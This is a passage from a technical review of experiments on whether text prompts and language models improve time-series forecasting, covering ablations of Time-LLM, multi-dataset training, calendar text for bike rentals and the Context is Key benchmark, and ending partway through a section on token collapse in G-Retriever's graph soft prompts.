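Deleting the prompt raised the error by one to three times the difference between two runs of the same system. Compared with the second row, random text is only 2% to 7% worse, and the 4-bit weights may account for that. The designed prompt could still help the full Llama a little, but none of these studies compared it with random text under equal conditions.

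### The same test with other language models

Sun, Qian and Tsang (2025) took Time-LLM apart more systematically in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models*. They trained four versions: with the prompt and the prototypes, with only one of the two, and with neither. They ran all four themselves, which avoids the problem of borrowed figures. Averaged over their datasets, the errors were:

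| Text in the system | GPT-2, seven datasets | Llama 2, four transformer datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.314 | 0.367 |
| Prompt only | 0.316 | 0.364 |
| Prototypes only | 0.319 | 0.363 |
| Prompt and prototypes | 0.319 | 0.360 |

Adding text makes GPT-2's forecasts slightly worse and Llama 2's slightly better. The results in each column vary by less than 2%, much less than the 8% or more that Jin and colleagues attributed to the prompt alone. GPT-2 without any text averages 0.352 on the four transformer datasets, which is better than Llama 2 with all the text.

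The pattern has no simple relation to model size. BERT, which is older and smaller than Llama 2, also did better with text, while two small models of Meta's OPT family did worst with the prompt alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that current ways of combining text and series do not suit all language models. Their results don't explain why only some models benefit.

They also replaced a growing share of the prompt's embeddings with random values. With GPT-2, the system did best when 10% of the prompt was random. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the error rose only about 2%, from 0.377 with the prompt intact to 0.384 with all of it replaced. If the model relied on the prompt's sentences, the error should have risen more.

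Sun and colleagues also built the prototypes from words related to time series, but the forecasts were no better than with prototypes chosen in other ways. The best prototypes came from principal component analysis, a purely statistical summary of the embedding table, but these did not clearly beat the version with no text.

### Do prompts act as adapters?

Niu and colleagues propose that text prompts seem to help because they add learnable parameters, as an adapter does, and that the text itself is incidental. This would explain why nonsense could work as well as a description.

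They support this with a comparison on OneFitsAll, an earlier forecaster by the same five researchers. It feeds patches to GPT-2, trains only the position embeddings and normalisation layers inside the model, and uses no text. They added either prefix tuning or LoRA to it and set the results beside Time-LLM with a six-layer GPT-2:

| Test | Time-LLM, with text | OneFitsAll, no text | OneFitsAll with prefix tuning | OneFitsAll with LoRA |
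|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.368 | 0.374 |
| ETTh1, 192 steps | 0.427 | 0.416 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| ETTm1, 96 steps | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.294 |
| ETTm1, 192 steps | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.329 |

Niu and colleagues interpret the gains from prefix tuning and LoRA as similar to those from text prompts. But their GPT-2 experiments do not include Time-LLM without a prompt, so they did not measure how much the text improved Time-LLM's forecasts. OneFitsAll, with neither text nor added modules, beats the prompted Time-LLM in every row of their table. On this evidence, the text may not improve forecasts at all. However, the two systems also differ in other ways, including what they train inside GPT-2, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the prompt.

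Even equal gains would not prove that two methods work in the same way, since a better sensor and a better algorithm can reduce a forecasting error by the same amount. Niu and colleagues compared only the final errors. To show a common mechanism, they would have had to examine the model's internals, for example by checking whether a text prompt and a trained prefix change the patches' activations in similar directions.

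Their adapter account also fits text prompts poorly, because a text prompt's tokens and their embeddings are fixed, so it has no learnable parameters. Time-LLM trains the same layers with or without a prompt in front of the patches. The prompt adds fixed keys and values that the patches can attend to, and the trained input layer can learn to use them. This would explain why nonsense works as well as a description, but it makes the prompt an untrained prefix rather than an adapter. The random embeddings fit the adapter account better because they are trainable.

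The number of trained parameters matters little. Adding one prefix vector of 768 trained parameters to OneFitsAll lowered the error on ETTh1 at 96 steps from 0.376 to 0.368. Twenty vectors gave the same 0.368, and LoRA, with more than four million trained parameters, reached only 0.373. If prompts helped by increasing the model's capacity, LoRA should have helped the most.

Because of this plateau, Niu and colleagues designed adapters specifically for time series. One uses a Fourier transform to split each patch into waves of different frequencies, passes the result through a trained layer and transforms it back. With this adapter alone, the error 96 steps ahead fell from 0.376 to 0.369 on ETTh1 and from 0.285 to 0.282 on ETTh2. With all three forecasting adapters, it fell to 0.366 and 0.269. This full version, on a six-layer GPT-2, comes within 8% of the published errors of Time-LLM with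 the full Llama, a model about 100 times larger. Niu and colleagues say it matches Time-LLM, although Time-LLM has lower errors in all four comparisons.

Later systems build on the idea of a trained prompt. *Instance-Adaptive Prompts as Context for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses no language. A small network turns each input series into its own soft prompt, which is placed before the patches in a frozen model trained on time series. All the prompt vectors share position 0 so the model does not treat them as extra readings.

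Other systems combine text with trained modules, which makes the text's contribution hard to isolate. *Time-Prompt* (Wang, Li and Lan, 2025) uses a written prompt, soft prompts selected for each series, and LoRA. The written prompt includes statistics and the recent readings as digits. The system beats Time-LLM on ETTh1, with an error of 0.430 against 0.449, averaged over several horizons. But the paper names LoRA as one of the most effective components, so the result gives little evidence about whether the written prompt helps.

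Niu and colleagues claim only that the effectiveness of text in helping language models analyse time series "has yet to be demonstrated", not that text cannot help. Their tests support this limited claim. The prompts they replaced were nearly static, and the statistics in them came from the same numbers as the patches, so the prompts gave the model almost no information that the patches lacked. Text that describes a particular case, such as a planned power cut, could add information, but their experiments did not cover such text.

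### Forecasting without the language model

If the words in a prompt contribute little, the language model that processes them may contribute little too. Tan and colleagues tested this on three forecasters, Time-LLM, OneFitsAll and CALF. Only Time-LLM has a written prompt, and OneFitsAll uses no text at all. CALF has two branches, each with a copy of GPT-2. One branch aligns the series with word embeddings and passes it through a frozen copy, while the other produces the forecast with a copy fine-tuned using LoRA. Training pushes the two branches towards similar representations.

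For each forecaster, they built three versions without the language model. The first sends the encoded series straight to the output layer. The second replaces the language model with a single attention layer, and the third replaces it with a single transformer block. The attention layer and the transformer block start from random weights and train with the rest of the system. In Time-LLM, removing the language model also removes the only part that could process the prompt.

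The tests covered 13 datasets and measured both squared and absolute error, giving 26 comparisons per forecaster. At least one replacement beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because each original is compared with the best of three replacements. If all four versions were equally good, one of the replacements would come first about three times in four, or 19 or 20 times out of 26. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what one would expect if the language model made no difference. Only the Time-LLM result clearly suggests that the language model makes forecasts worse. Simply removing it lowered the squared error on eight of the 13 datasets, raised it on four and left it the same on one.

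The count for Time-LLM also depends on Tan and colleagues' own runs. On the eight datasets for which Jin and colleagues published results, the best replacement beats the published squared error only on ETTh1 and Weather. Comparing versions that one team trained with the same code is fairer, so the 26 wins are meaningful, but a careful rerun of Time-LLM with different settings could reduce them.

In the same results, OneFitsAll, which uses no text and has about 91 million parameters, had a lower squared error than Time-LLM, which uses a prompt and has 6.65 billion parameters, on eight of the 13 datasets. Time-LLM had the lower error on four, and they tied on ETTh1. In the original Time-LLM paper, Jin and colleagues had reported an average advantage of 12% over OneFitsAll.

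Forecasting with a language model takes longer, sometimes much longer. To forecast 96 steps of the Weather data, Time-LLM trained for 3,003 minutes, or about 50 hours, even though its language model was frozen. Without the language model, training took 1.91 minutes. OneFitsAll trained for 152 minutes with GPT-2 and 16 without it. At prediction time, Time-LLM took on average 28 times as long as its replacements, OneFitsAll 2.3 times and CALF 1.2 times.

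### Random weights and shuffled inputs

A language model could still be useful because of what it learned from text. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained four versions of CALF, using either GPT-2's pretrained weights or random ones, with and without further training of the language model. They compared the versions on eight datasets with two error measures, which gave 16 comparisons. The version with random weights and further training did best in eight of them, the pretrained version without further training in five, and the pretrained version with further training in three. The version with random weights and no further training was never best.

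They conclude that pretraining on text is unnecessary for forecasting. The results support this when the model's weights can still be trained. Even if forecasting needs neither kind of fixed weights, pretrained ones beat random ones on seven of the eight datasets by both measures, though by only about 3% at most.

Another test shuffled the input readings. Language models depend heavily on word order, and supporters of using them for forecasting hope that this sensitivity to order carries over to time series. If it did, shuffling should hurt a forecaster with a language model more than one without. On ETTh1, a complete shuffle raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8%, and the errors of the versions without a language model by 50.3% to 56.0%. All these systems use the order of the readings, and to about the same degree with or without the language model.

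On the Illness dataset, which records weekly rates of flu-like illness, Time-LLM was more sensitive to the order of its input than the replacements were. A complete shuffle raised its error by 99.0%, compared with 73% to 77% for the replacements, and swapping the two halves of the input raised it by 34.9%, compared with 13% to 18%. Tan and colleagues write that forecasters with language models were no more vulnerable to shuffling than those without, which is true of ETTh1 but not of Time-LLM on Illness. The Illness dataset covers only 966 weeks, however, so it is weak evidence either way.

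When trained on only a tenth of the data, a setting where knowledge from pretraining should help the most, Time-LLM did about equally well with and without its language model. In CALF, removing the language model gave the best result in 10 of 14 comparisons.

Like Niu and colleagues, they do not generalise to every use of language models. They write that it would be short-sighted to say such models have no place in time series analysis, and recommend tasks that involve both time series and language. Their experiments cover only forecasting, on evenly spaced readings, with one model trained for each dataset.

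### Training on many datasets at once

In the main reply, *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) challenge that last condition. They argue that a small, uniform dataset gives a language model no chance to use its general knowledge. They trained on 55 datasets at once, from fields such as transport, energy, health and sales, and tested on the unused parts of ten of these and on seven datasets excluded from training. The whole collection has more than eight billion observations.

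The system reads 512 time steps, cuts them into patches of 32, and forecasts between 96 and 720 steps ahead. It uses all the layers of GPT-2 and has two forms. In the frozen form, the patches first attend to a condensed set of word embeddings, much as in Time-LLM, and GPT-2 does not change. In the fine-tuned form, training also updates GPT-2. Both forms receive a written prompt.

They compared three versions of each form: GPT-2 with its pretrained weights, GPT-2 with random weights, and no language model. All three trained on the same collection. This table gives the squared errors of the frozen form on 11 of the 17 test datasets, averaged over four horizons:

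| Dataset | In the training collection? | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Yes | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |
| ETTm1 | Yes | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.328 |
| Traffic | Yes | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Electricity | Yes | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| ETTh2 | Yes | 0.348 | 0.377 | 0.363 |
| Exchange rates | Yes | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Wind power | No | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
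| Solar power | No | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| ZafNoo (sap flow in plants) | No | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 |
| NASDAQ (share prices) | No | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| PEMS (road occupancy) | No | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 |

The pretrained version was best on six of the ten datasets from the collection and on six of the seven new ones. The fine-tuned version was best on seven of the ten and five of the seven.

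Qiu and colleagues stress that pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 datasets when the language model is frozen. This is a weak test of pretraining, because a frozen random network scrambles the signal and is never trained. Its absolute error was higher than with no language model on every dataset. Fine-tuning makes the comparison fairer, since the random version can learn from the same data. The pretrained weights then did better on 12 of the 17 datasets. The margin ranged from large, as on Wind (0.963 against 1.324), to small, as on the Beijing air-quality data (0.688 against 0.706).

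Without GPT-2, the frozen form has only a light encoder and decoder and the layer that aligns patches with words. It was not compared with a small transformer trained from scratch on the same 55 datasets, the strongest kind of baseline that Tan and colleagues used, which might have closed part of the gap. In the fine-tuned form, the randomly initialized GPT-2 is roughly such a baseline, and it beat the version without a language model on all seven new datasets. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having a trainable transformer, whether or not it was pretrained on language.

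### When the language model helps

The datasets where the language model helps have a lot of what Qiu and colleagues call shifting, which measures how far the distribution of a series moves over time. Exchange rates are one example. The frozen form did best without GPT-2 on four datasets in the collection (ETTh1, ETTm1, Traffic and Electricity), all of which have little shifting. When Qiu and colleagues increased the shifting in artificial series without changing other properties, the pretrained model's advantage grew.

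In a further test, a small trained router sent each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. With GPT-2 frozen, the router sent 14% of the Electricity patches and 17% of the ETTh1 patches through the model, compared with 70% for Exchange and 84% for the Beijing air-quality data. When GPT-2 had random weights, the share on the new datasets fell to between 14% and 26%. The router used GPT-2 mostly where GPT-2 reduced the error, which fits the results of the comparison.

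These findings show that pretraining on text can help a forecasting model that has trained on many kinds of series, especially on a dataset that was not in its training data. This overturns Tan and colleagues' broad conclusion that pretraining on text has nothing to offer forecasting. Their measurements remain valid, but they did not test this case.

Tan and colleagues' narrower conclusion still holds: on familiar benchmarks, a forecaster trained on one dataset usually needs no language model. Even after training on 55 datasets, the forecaster with a frozen GPT-2 did worse than the one without GPT-2 on ETTh1, ETTm1, Traffic and Electricity, four of the field's most used datasets. Qiu and colleagues object that earlier studies used only the shallow layers of language models, but the Time-LLM that Tan and colleagues tested had 6.65 billion parameters, nearly as many as a full Llama. The new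 study doesn't repeat the shuffling tests or the measurements of training time, so those results also stand.

### The prompt in the larger study

Qiu and colleagues also removed the written prompt, which seems to matter much more here than in Time-LLM. The table shows the average squared errors for the frozen form. The last row averages their results for the separate datasets.

| Version | Ten datasets from the collection | Seven new datasets |
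|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with prompt | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| GPT-2 without prompt | 0.488 | 0.673 |
| No language model | 0.493 | 0.761 |

Without the prompt, GPT-2 loses most of its advantage over using no language model. Qiu and colleagues repeated the test in both forms of the system with two sizes of Qwen-3, a newer model family from Alibaba. Removing the prompt raised the error every time, by 2% to 11% on datasets from the collection and by 14% to 34% on new ones. A larger language model did not reliably reduce the error, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that better prompts help more than bigger models.

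The averages on the new datasets depend on NASDAQ, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the first row and the last. That dataset has only 1,244 time steps. The system reads 512 steps and forecasts up to 720, so at most 13 overlapping windows fit at the longest horizon, and a few unusual weeks on the stock market could change the result.

Qiu and colleagues also did not test random text of the same length, the control that Niu and colleagues introduced. Each prompt names the dataset, describes it in a sentence, states the task and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the input window. Qiu and colleagues removed all of this together and take the result as evidence of "semantic guidance", but it may be due to the loss of the three numbers or just of the extra tokens.

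Any improvement could plausibly come from the numbers in the prompt rather than its meaning. The system rescales every window before cutting it into patches, which removes the original level and range of the series. If the minimum, maximum and median are computed before rescaling, the prompt contains information that the patches have lost. GPT-2 could use these numbers without understanding the sentence around them.

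Two more runs would separate these explanations. Both would keep the three numbers, but one would replace the sentences with nonsense and the other would replace them with the description of an unrelated dataset, for example by describing wind readings as share prices. If neither change raised the error, the meaning of the words would be irrelevant at this scale too. If the false description raised the error more than the nonsense did, the model would have to be using what the description means.

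## When does text help a forecast?

Most of the prompts in the earlier forecasting tests added little information to the numbers. A sentence like "the substation will close on Friday" adds more, because past readings could not reveal the closure. Holidays, planned closures and physical limits can all affect future values without showing up in past ones.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this difference on artificial series. Each series has a point where its trend changes, and a short text gives the new direction, for example "decreasing trend". In one version the change happens during the history, so the text repeats what the numbers show. In the other it happens exactly where the forecast begins, so only the text gives the direction. They built similar pairs for changes in seasonal pattern and for spikes. The mean squared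 errors were:

| What the text describes | Text adds information: without text | Text adds information: with text | Text repeats the numbers: without text | Text repeats the numbers: with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 | 0.477 | 0.449 | 0.428 |
| Seasonal pattern | 0.299 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.851 | 3.267 | 5.798 | 5.714 |

Text that added information cut the error by 41% for trends, 97% for seasonal patterns and 15% for spikes, while text that only repeated the numbers made almost no difference. However, these series were built so that one short phrase gives the answer, and real text rarely contains such a phrase.

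### Calendar text and bike rentals

Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026) ran a controlled test on real data for their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*. They used four days of hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., to forecast the next two days. Their system closely follows Time-LLM, but its frozen language model is Qwen2.5, with either 0.5 billion or 7 billion parameters.

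The static prompt describes the bike-sharing system, its daily, weekly and seasonal patterns, and the task. The sample-specific text adds each window's dates, weekdays and hours, for example that the forecast starts "at Tuesday at 7AM on August 7". A control shuffles these descriptions among the windows, so a Monday morning may come with the description of a Saturday evening.

Calendar text can help here because four days of rentals don't always reveal the day of the week. A history from Monday to Thursday looks much like one from Tuesday to Friday, since both show four days of commuting. But the next two days are Friday and Saturday in the first case, and Saturday and Sunday in the second.

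Michaelsson and Nguyen trained a separate system for each combination of text and model size, with these squared errors on the test data:

| Text | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| Static | 0.373 | 0.416 |
| Sample-specific | 0.366 | 0.356 |
| Sample-specific, shuffled | 0.379 | 0.424 |

For the larger model, sample-specific text reduced the error by 18% compared with no text, and shuffling the descriptions removed nearly all of that gain. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) in a test that accounts for the overlap between neighbouring windows. The static prompt had no significant effect on either model, which agrees with the earlier tests of random prompts. For the smaller model, none of the text conditions differed significantly from using no text, and the difference between correct and shuffled descriptions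 was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

The shuffled prompts contain the same descriptions as the correct ones, and every condition trains the same layers, so extra tokens or trainable parameters cannot explain the larger model's gain. Michaelsson and Nguyen rightly take this as evidence against a general claim that prompts work only as adapters. But the system given shuffled prompts was also trained on them, so it could have learned to ignore the descriptions. The experiment shows that correct dates help, but it does not test how a system trained on correct dates would respond to a false one.

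The 18% gain also starts from a poor forecast, since the 7B model without text did significantly worse than the 0.5B model. The best result, 0.356, is only 4% better than the 0.372 of the 0.5B model without text, which was the best language-model system without text. With sample-specific text, the two sizes do not differ significantly (p = 0.272). Both sizes used the same learning rate, so the 7B model may have done badly without text partly because that rate did not suit it.

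Michaelsson and Nguyen suggest that a larger model has more knowledge about dates for the text to activate, but they did not look inside the models to check this. The text also states the weekday and the hour directly, which could be a simpler explanation for much of the gain. A small forecaster could receive the same facts as numbers, with a 1 for Monday and a 2 for Tuesday. The thesis has no such baseline, so it shows that calendar information helps, but not that the information has to be given as language.

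### Ordinary days and special dates

The strongest comparison model in the thesis is PatchTST, a transformer with fewer than half a million parameters that trains from scratch on the readings alone. Its error was 0.381, against 0.356 for the 7B model with sample-specific text, but this difference is not significant (p = 0.115). Adding the text raised the 7B model's training time from 3 to 32 minutes per pass through the data.

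Michaelsson and Nguyen then split the test windows by whether the forecast included one of seven special dates. On the 450 windows that did, the 7B model's error was 18.4% lower than PatchTST's (p = 0.043). On the other 3,031 it was 3.7% lower, which is not significant. The results for individual dates vary widely:

| Date in 2012 | Change in error compared with PatchTST |
|---|---|
| 11 September | −59% |
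| Christmas Eve | −45% |
| Christmas Day | −42% |
| Labor Day | −26% |
| Thanksgiving | −1% |
| Veterans Day | +9% |
| Columbus Day | +21% |

The prompts contain dates but no holiday names, so a gain at Christmas could mean that the language model already associated 25 December with the holiday. But the training data include Christmas 2011, so the trained layers may have learned something from that. The largest gain is on 11 September, a day of remembrance but not a public holiday, which fits the holiday explanation poorly. The comparison is also with PatchTST instead of the same 7B model without text, so some of the advantage may not come from the prompt.

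The statistical evidence for special dates is also weak. The 450 windows overlap heavily and cover only seven days of one year. Michaelsson and Nguyen planned 14 comparisons but did not correct for multiple tests. A simple correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The 7B model's main results would remain significant, but the result for special dates would not.

The researchers trained each system only once, and the full experiment covers one dataset and one family of models. They also trained the best version on measurements from six mobile network cells, supplied by the telecoms company Ericsson. It matched PatchTST overall, with an error of 0.679 against 0.676. They didn't train a version without text on these measurements, so the result shows that the system works on other data but not that the text helps there.

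### Fourteen datasets with text

Zhang and colleagues also studied a wider range of real data, using 14 datasets from fields such as health, energy, traffic and retail. They compared forecasters that use only numbers with two kinds of system that add text. In the aligned systems, separate encoders turn the series and the text into vectors, and trained layers combine them. In the prompted systems, a language model receives the serialised history and the text, then writes the forecast without training on the task.

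Forecasters without text had the lowest squared error on six datasets, aligned systems on six and prompted systems on two. For a direct comparison, one can take Chronos, a model that Amazon pretrained on many time series, with and without aligned text. Text lowered its error on eight datasets and raised it on six, and the average difference was not significant. Some of the changes were large:

| Dataset | Chronos without text | Chronos with text |
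|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.596 | 0.497 |
| Environment | 0.466 | 0.422 |
| Climate | 1.200 | 1.077 |
| Weather | 0.184 | 0.248 |
| Health | 1.169 | 1.370 |
| Economy | 0.061 | 0.153 |

To test how much the content of the text matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced the text in seven datasets with their own. The most explicit version gave the exact change at the next time step, taken from the true future. Vaguer versions gave the average change over 3 or 10 steps, a description of the future in words, or a possible event behind it. The forecasts got worse as the text became less informative, and a description of the past gave the highest error. Real forecasters don't have text taken from the future, but the test shows that these systems can use informative text. When real text doesn't improve their forecasts, it may not contain useful information about the future.

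Whether text helps a forecast can depend on how the system combines it with the numbers. On five datasets where text had helped Chronos, the average error was 0.412 without text. Adding the text vector to the series vector lowered the error to 0.364, but joining the two vectors end to end gave 0.419, slightly worse than using no text.

Text also helped more on larger datasets and with forecasters that did worse on numbers alone. Part of the second pattern comes from how improvement is measured, since a forecaster with a high error has more room to improve. In the bike-rental results, too, the system that forecast worst without text gained the most from it.

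Zhang and colleagues list a high-capacity text model as another condition, but their evidence supports this mainly for prompted systems. In aligned systems, the size of the text model was only slightly and very unevenly related to the error, and Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than the much smaller BERT-base. This is a reason not to generalise from the two model sizes in the thesis.

### A benchmark where the text is essential

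A forecaster loses nothing by ignoring uninformative text. The Context is Key benchmark, published by Andrew Williams and colleagues in 2025, avoids this problem by using 71 hand-designed tasks that each need their text for an accurate forecast. The tasks cover seven fields, including climate, energy, transport and public safety. Some texts describe future conditions or related variables, and 14 tasks impose a numerical limit. Text can also help by explaining past data, even if it adds nothing about the future. In one task, the text explains that zeros in the history come from periods of maintenance, so a good forecaster should disregard them and continue the underlying pattern.

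Some forecasting tasks provide very few past observations. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 26 public safety tasks have only three to six each, which leaves the text as the main source of information.

The benchmark scores a whole distribution of possible futures, which researchers usually estimate from 25 sampled forecasts. The basic measure is the continuous ranked probability score:

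$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,z)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(u)-\mathbf{1}\{u\ge z\}\right)^2\,du$$

Here $F(u)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $u$, and $z$ is the value that occurs. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{u\ge z\}$ is 1 when $u$ is at least $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and if a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the score equals the absolute error. If the text concerns only part of the forecast period, the benchmark gives that part half of the total weight, regardless of its length. It also rescales scores so that they are comparable across tasks, and penalizes forecasts that break a limit stated in the text.

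Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, ran large language models on these tasks with and without the text. The models received the history as numbers and wrote their forecasts directly:

| Model | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 |

Without text, all three score close to the large version of Chronos (0.492). With text, Claude's error falls by 78% and Gemini's by 76%. These are the largest effects of text on real series in any of these studies, and the models needed no training on the task. The benchmark selects for such effects, so it shows what models can do with decisive text but doesn't measure how often forecasters will have it.

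Small models did much worse. Even with the text, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.592 and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion scored 0.687, both worse than Chronos without any text. Among mid-sized models, size did not reliably predict performance, since Qwen2.5 did worse with 32 billion parameters (0.397) than with 14 billion (0.247).

### Understanding the text but missing the forecast

A model can fail on such a task because it misunderstands the text or because it cannot turn a correct understanding into numbers. To tell these apart, Ashok and colleagues asked models to explain how the text should affect the forecast before giving one. They wrote a correct explanation for each task and had five people check it. Three language models then judged whether each model's explanation contained the key points, and they agreed with human annotators in more than 90% of a sample.

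A forecast counted as improved if the text cut the error by at least half in the part of the forecast the text concerned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, both explaining the effect correctly and improving the forecast on 75% of tasks. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly failed at the explanation. Larger models usually explained the effect correctly but did not always produce a better forecast, which Ashok and colleagues call the "Execution Gap".

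The size of this gap depends on the cut-off. A model that explains the text correctly and reduces its error by 40% still counts as a failure, even though the text clearly helped. But Ashok and colleagues found the same pattern with cut-offs from 30% to 80%. The gap also shows that a model can correctly explain what a text implies and then produce a forecast that does not follow from it.

One remedy is to have a numerical model make the forecast and ask the language model only to correct it using the text. Ashok and colleagues tried this with three numerical forecasters and two ways of correcting their forecasts. For 13 of 17 language models, at least one of the six combinations beat direct prompting. Picking the best of six inflates that count, so the size of some gains is better evidence. GPT-4o's score improved from 0.317 to 0.184 and GPT-5.2's from 0.271 to 0.167, where lower is better.

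Having a language model correct a numerical forecast can also give worse results than prompting it directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.114 on its own (lower is better) but 0.299 when it corrected the median forecast of Lag-Llama, a numerical model. Its best combination with a numerical model scored 0.110, hardly better than direct prompting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without a numerical model.

A simpler remedy was to add one worked example to the prompt, containing another series, its text and the true outcome. This improved forecasts from 14 of 16 models and cut GPT-4o's error by 48%, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5.

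### Choosing among numerical forecasts

Nguyen and colleagues go further and do not let the language model write or change any forecast values. Their method treats forecasting as a search through possible futures:

1. A frozen numerical model, either Chronos or Google's TimesFM, proposes eight continuations for the next stretch of the series.
2. The language model decides whether the text is relevant to that stretch and, if so, ranks the continuations.
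3. The numerical model extends a selected continuation to the end of the forecast period.
4. The language model scores the finished forecast from 0 to 9 for how well it fits the text and the history.
5. The method repeats this 64 times, using earlier scores to decide which continuations to explore next.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for this design partly because direct forecasts can fail badly. They tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on Time-MMD, a collection of real series paired with written reports. One series gives the percentage of patients with flu-like illness, which stays between 0 and 8. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step and then wrote a forecast, its mean squared error on this series was about $3\times10^{14}$. They say the model produced counts of patients instead of percentages because the reports contain no numbers. That cannot be the whole explanation,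 because their prompt also listed the past values, which showed the correct scale.

On Context is Key, the search improved Chronos's score from 0.274 to about 0.26, and TimesFM's from 0.254 to between 0.245 and 0.251. These scores are not comparable with those of Ashok and colleagues, who report 0.492 for Chronos on the same benchmark. The improvements are consistent across all four language models but small. Qwen2.5 7B got the best score in the comparison, 0.220, by reasoning step by step and then writing the forecast itself. With the same prompt, the other three language models did at least 27% worse than TimesFM.

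The apparent gains on Time-MMD are much larger, but they do not show how much the text contributed. With Qwen2.5 7B as the guide, Chronos's average error fell from 1.883 to 0.744. The first figure comes from a single random forecast per window, while the search picks a forecast near the centre of 64, and choosing a central forecast would reduce the error even without the text. Removing the language model's ranking step raised the error with Chronos to 0.946, but lowered it slightly with TimesFM, from 0.772 to 0.751.

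The search can select only from the forecasts that the numerical model proposes. If a factory is about to close and none of those forecasts falls to zero, the language model cannot choose the right one, however well it understands the announcement. A language model that writes the numbers itself doesn't have this limit. Nguyen and colleagues describe failures in small models, but the large models that Ashok and colleagues tested made good direct forecasts, and companies have since released stronger ones. Leaving the numbers to a separate model may therefore make sense only when the language model is small.

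### The conditions for steering

Text helps most clearly when it adds information relevant to the particular forecast that the history lacks, such as the direction of a coming change, the weekday, a limit, or the reason for a run of zeros. The information also needs to be specific enough to translate into numbers. Descriptions of the dataset and summaries of past readings do not meet these conditions.

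The system must also be able to make that translation. It can learn from many examples of series paired with text, as the bike-rental system did from about 12,000 overlapping windows, or a large language model can do it without training. A larger model alone is not enough, since the 7B model in the thesis did not improve significantly with a static prompt.

Text can also make a forecast worse. Nguyen and colleagues added sentences from other tasks to the texts in Context is Key, leaving the original text and the series unchanged. Error rose by about 20% for direct prompting and about 29% for step-by-step prompting, making both less accurate than a numerical model with no text. The error of their search method rose by only about 2%, but the correct text had improved its forecasts by only 1% to 6%.

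## Do graph tokens carry the graph to the model?

G-Retriever gives its frozen language model every graph twice, as a graph token and as serialised text. He et al. concluded that the two forms complement each other, but the text alone could give the model everything it needs.

Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues tested the token itself in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, published in October 2026. They trained G-Retriever again with its public code and ran it on the three benchmarks from the original paper:

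- ExplaGraphs asks whether one argument supports or counters another, and supplies a small graph of common-sense concepts. It has 554 test questions.
- SceneGraphs asks about the objects in a picture, using a graph of their attributes and positions. The tests cover its first 2,000 questions.
- WebQSP has 1,628 factual questions about Freebase, a large knowledge graph. Writing out an average WebQSP graph would take about 100,000 tokens, so G-Retriever first selects a part that takes about 610.

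### Different graphs, nearly identical tokens

To compare tokens, the researchers used cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995. The distance between the vectors is the same as before, but their cosine is close to 1 because the shared (10, 10) makes up most of each vector.

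Similarly, G-Retriever's projector removes most of the variation between questions in the graph encoder's outputs. The average cosine similarity across questions is between 0.42 and 0.69 for the encoder's outputs, and between 0.985 and 0.998 for the graph tokens the projector produces. Di Francesco and colleagues call this token collapse. They found it with three graph encoders, with Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B as the language model, and with LoRA.

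Each collapsed token is a large shared vector plus a small part that depends on the graph. The graph-dependent part is 4% to 12% as long as the shared vector, and the whole token is 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word embedding. A language model could still respond to these differences, so the cosines alone do not show that the token is useless.

### Replacing the token

Substitution tests can show whether the differences matter, but small changes in accuracy are hard to interpret here. When the researchers ran the same trained system twice on WebQSP, 63% of the answers changed in wording and the score changed by one point. They therefore counted an effect only if it exceeded two points and had a p-value below 0.05.

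| What the model receives | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token and serialised graph | 85.6% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Average token | 85.4% | 81.0% | 68.5% |
| Another question's token | 84.3% | 80.2% | 69.4% |
| Token computed from another graph | 84.5% | 80.3% | 69.8% |
| Zero token | 3.6% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Correct token, no serialised graph | 66.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
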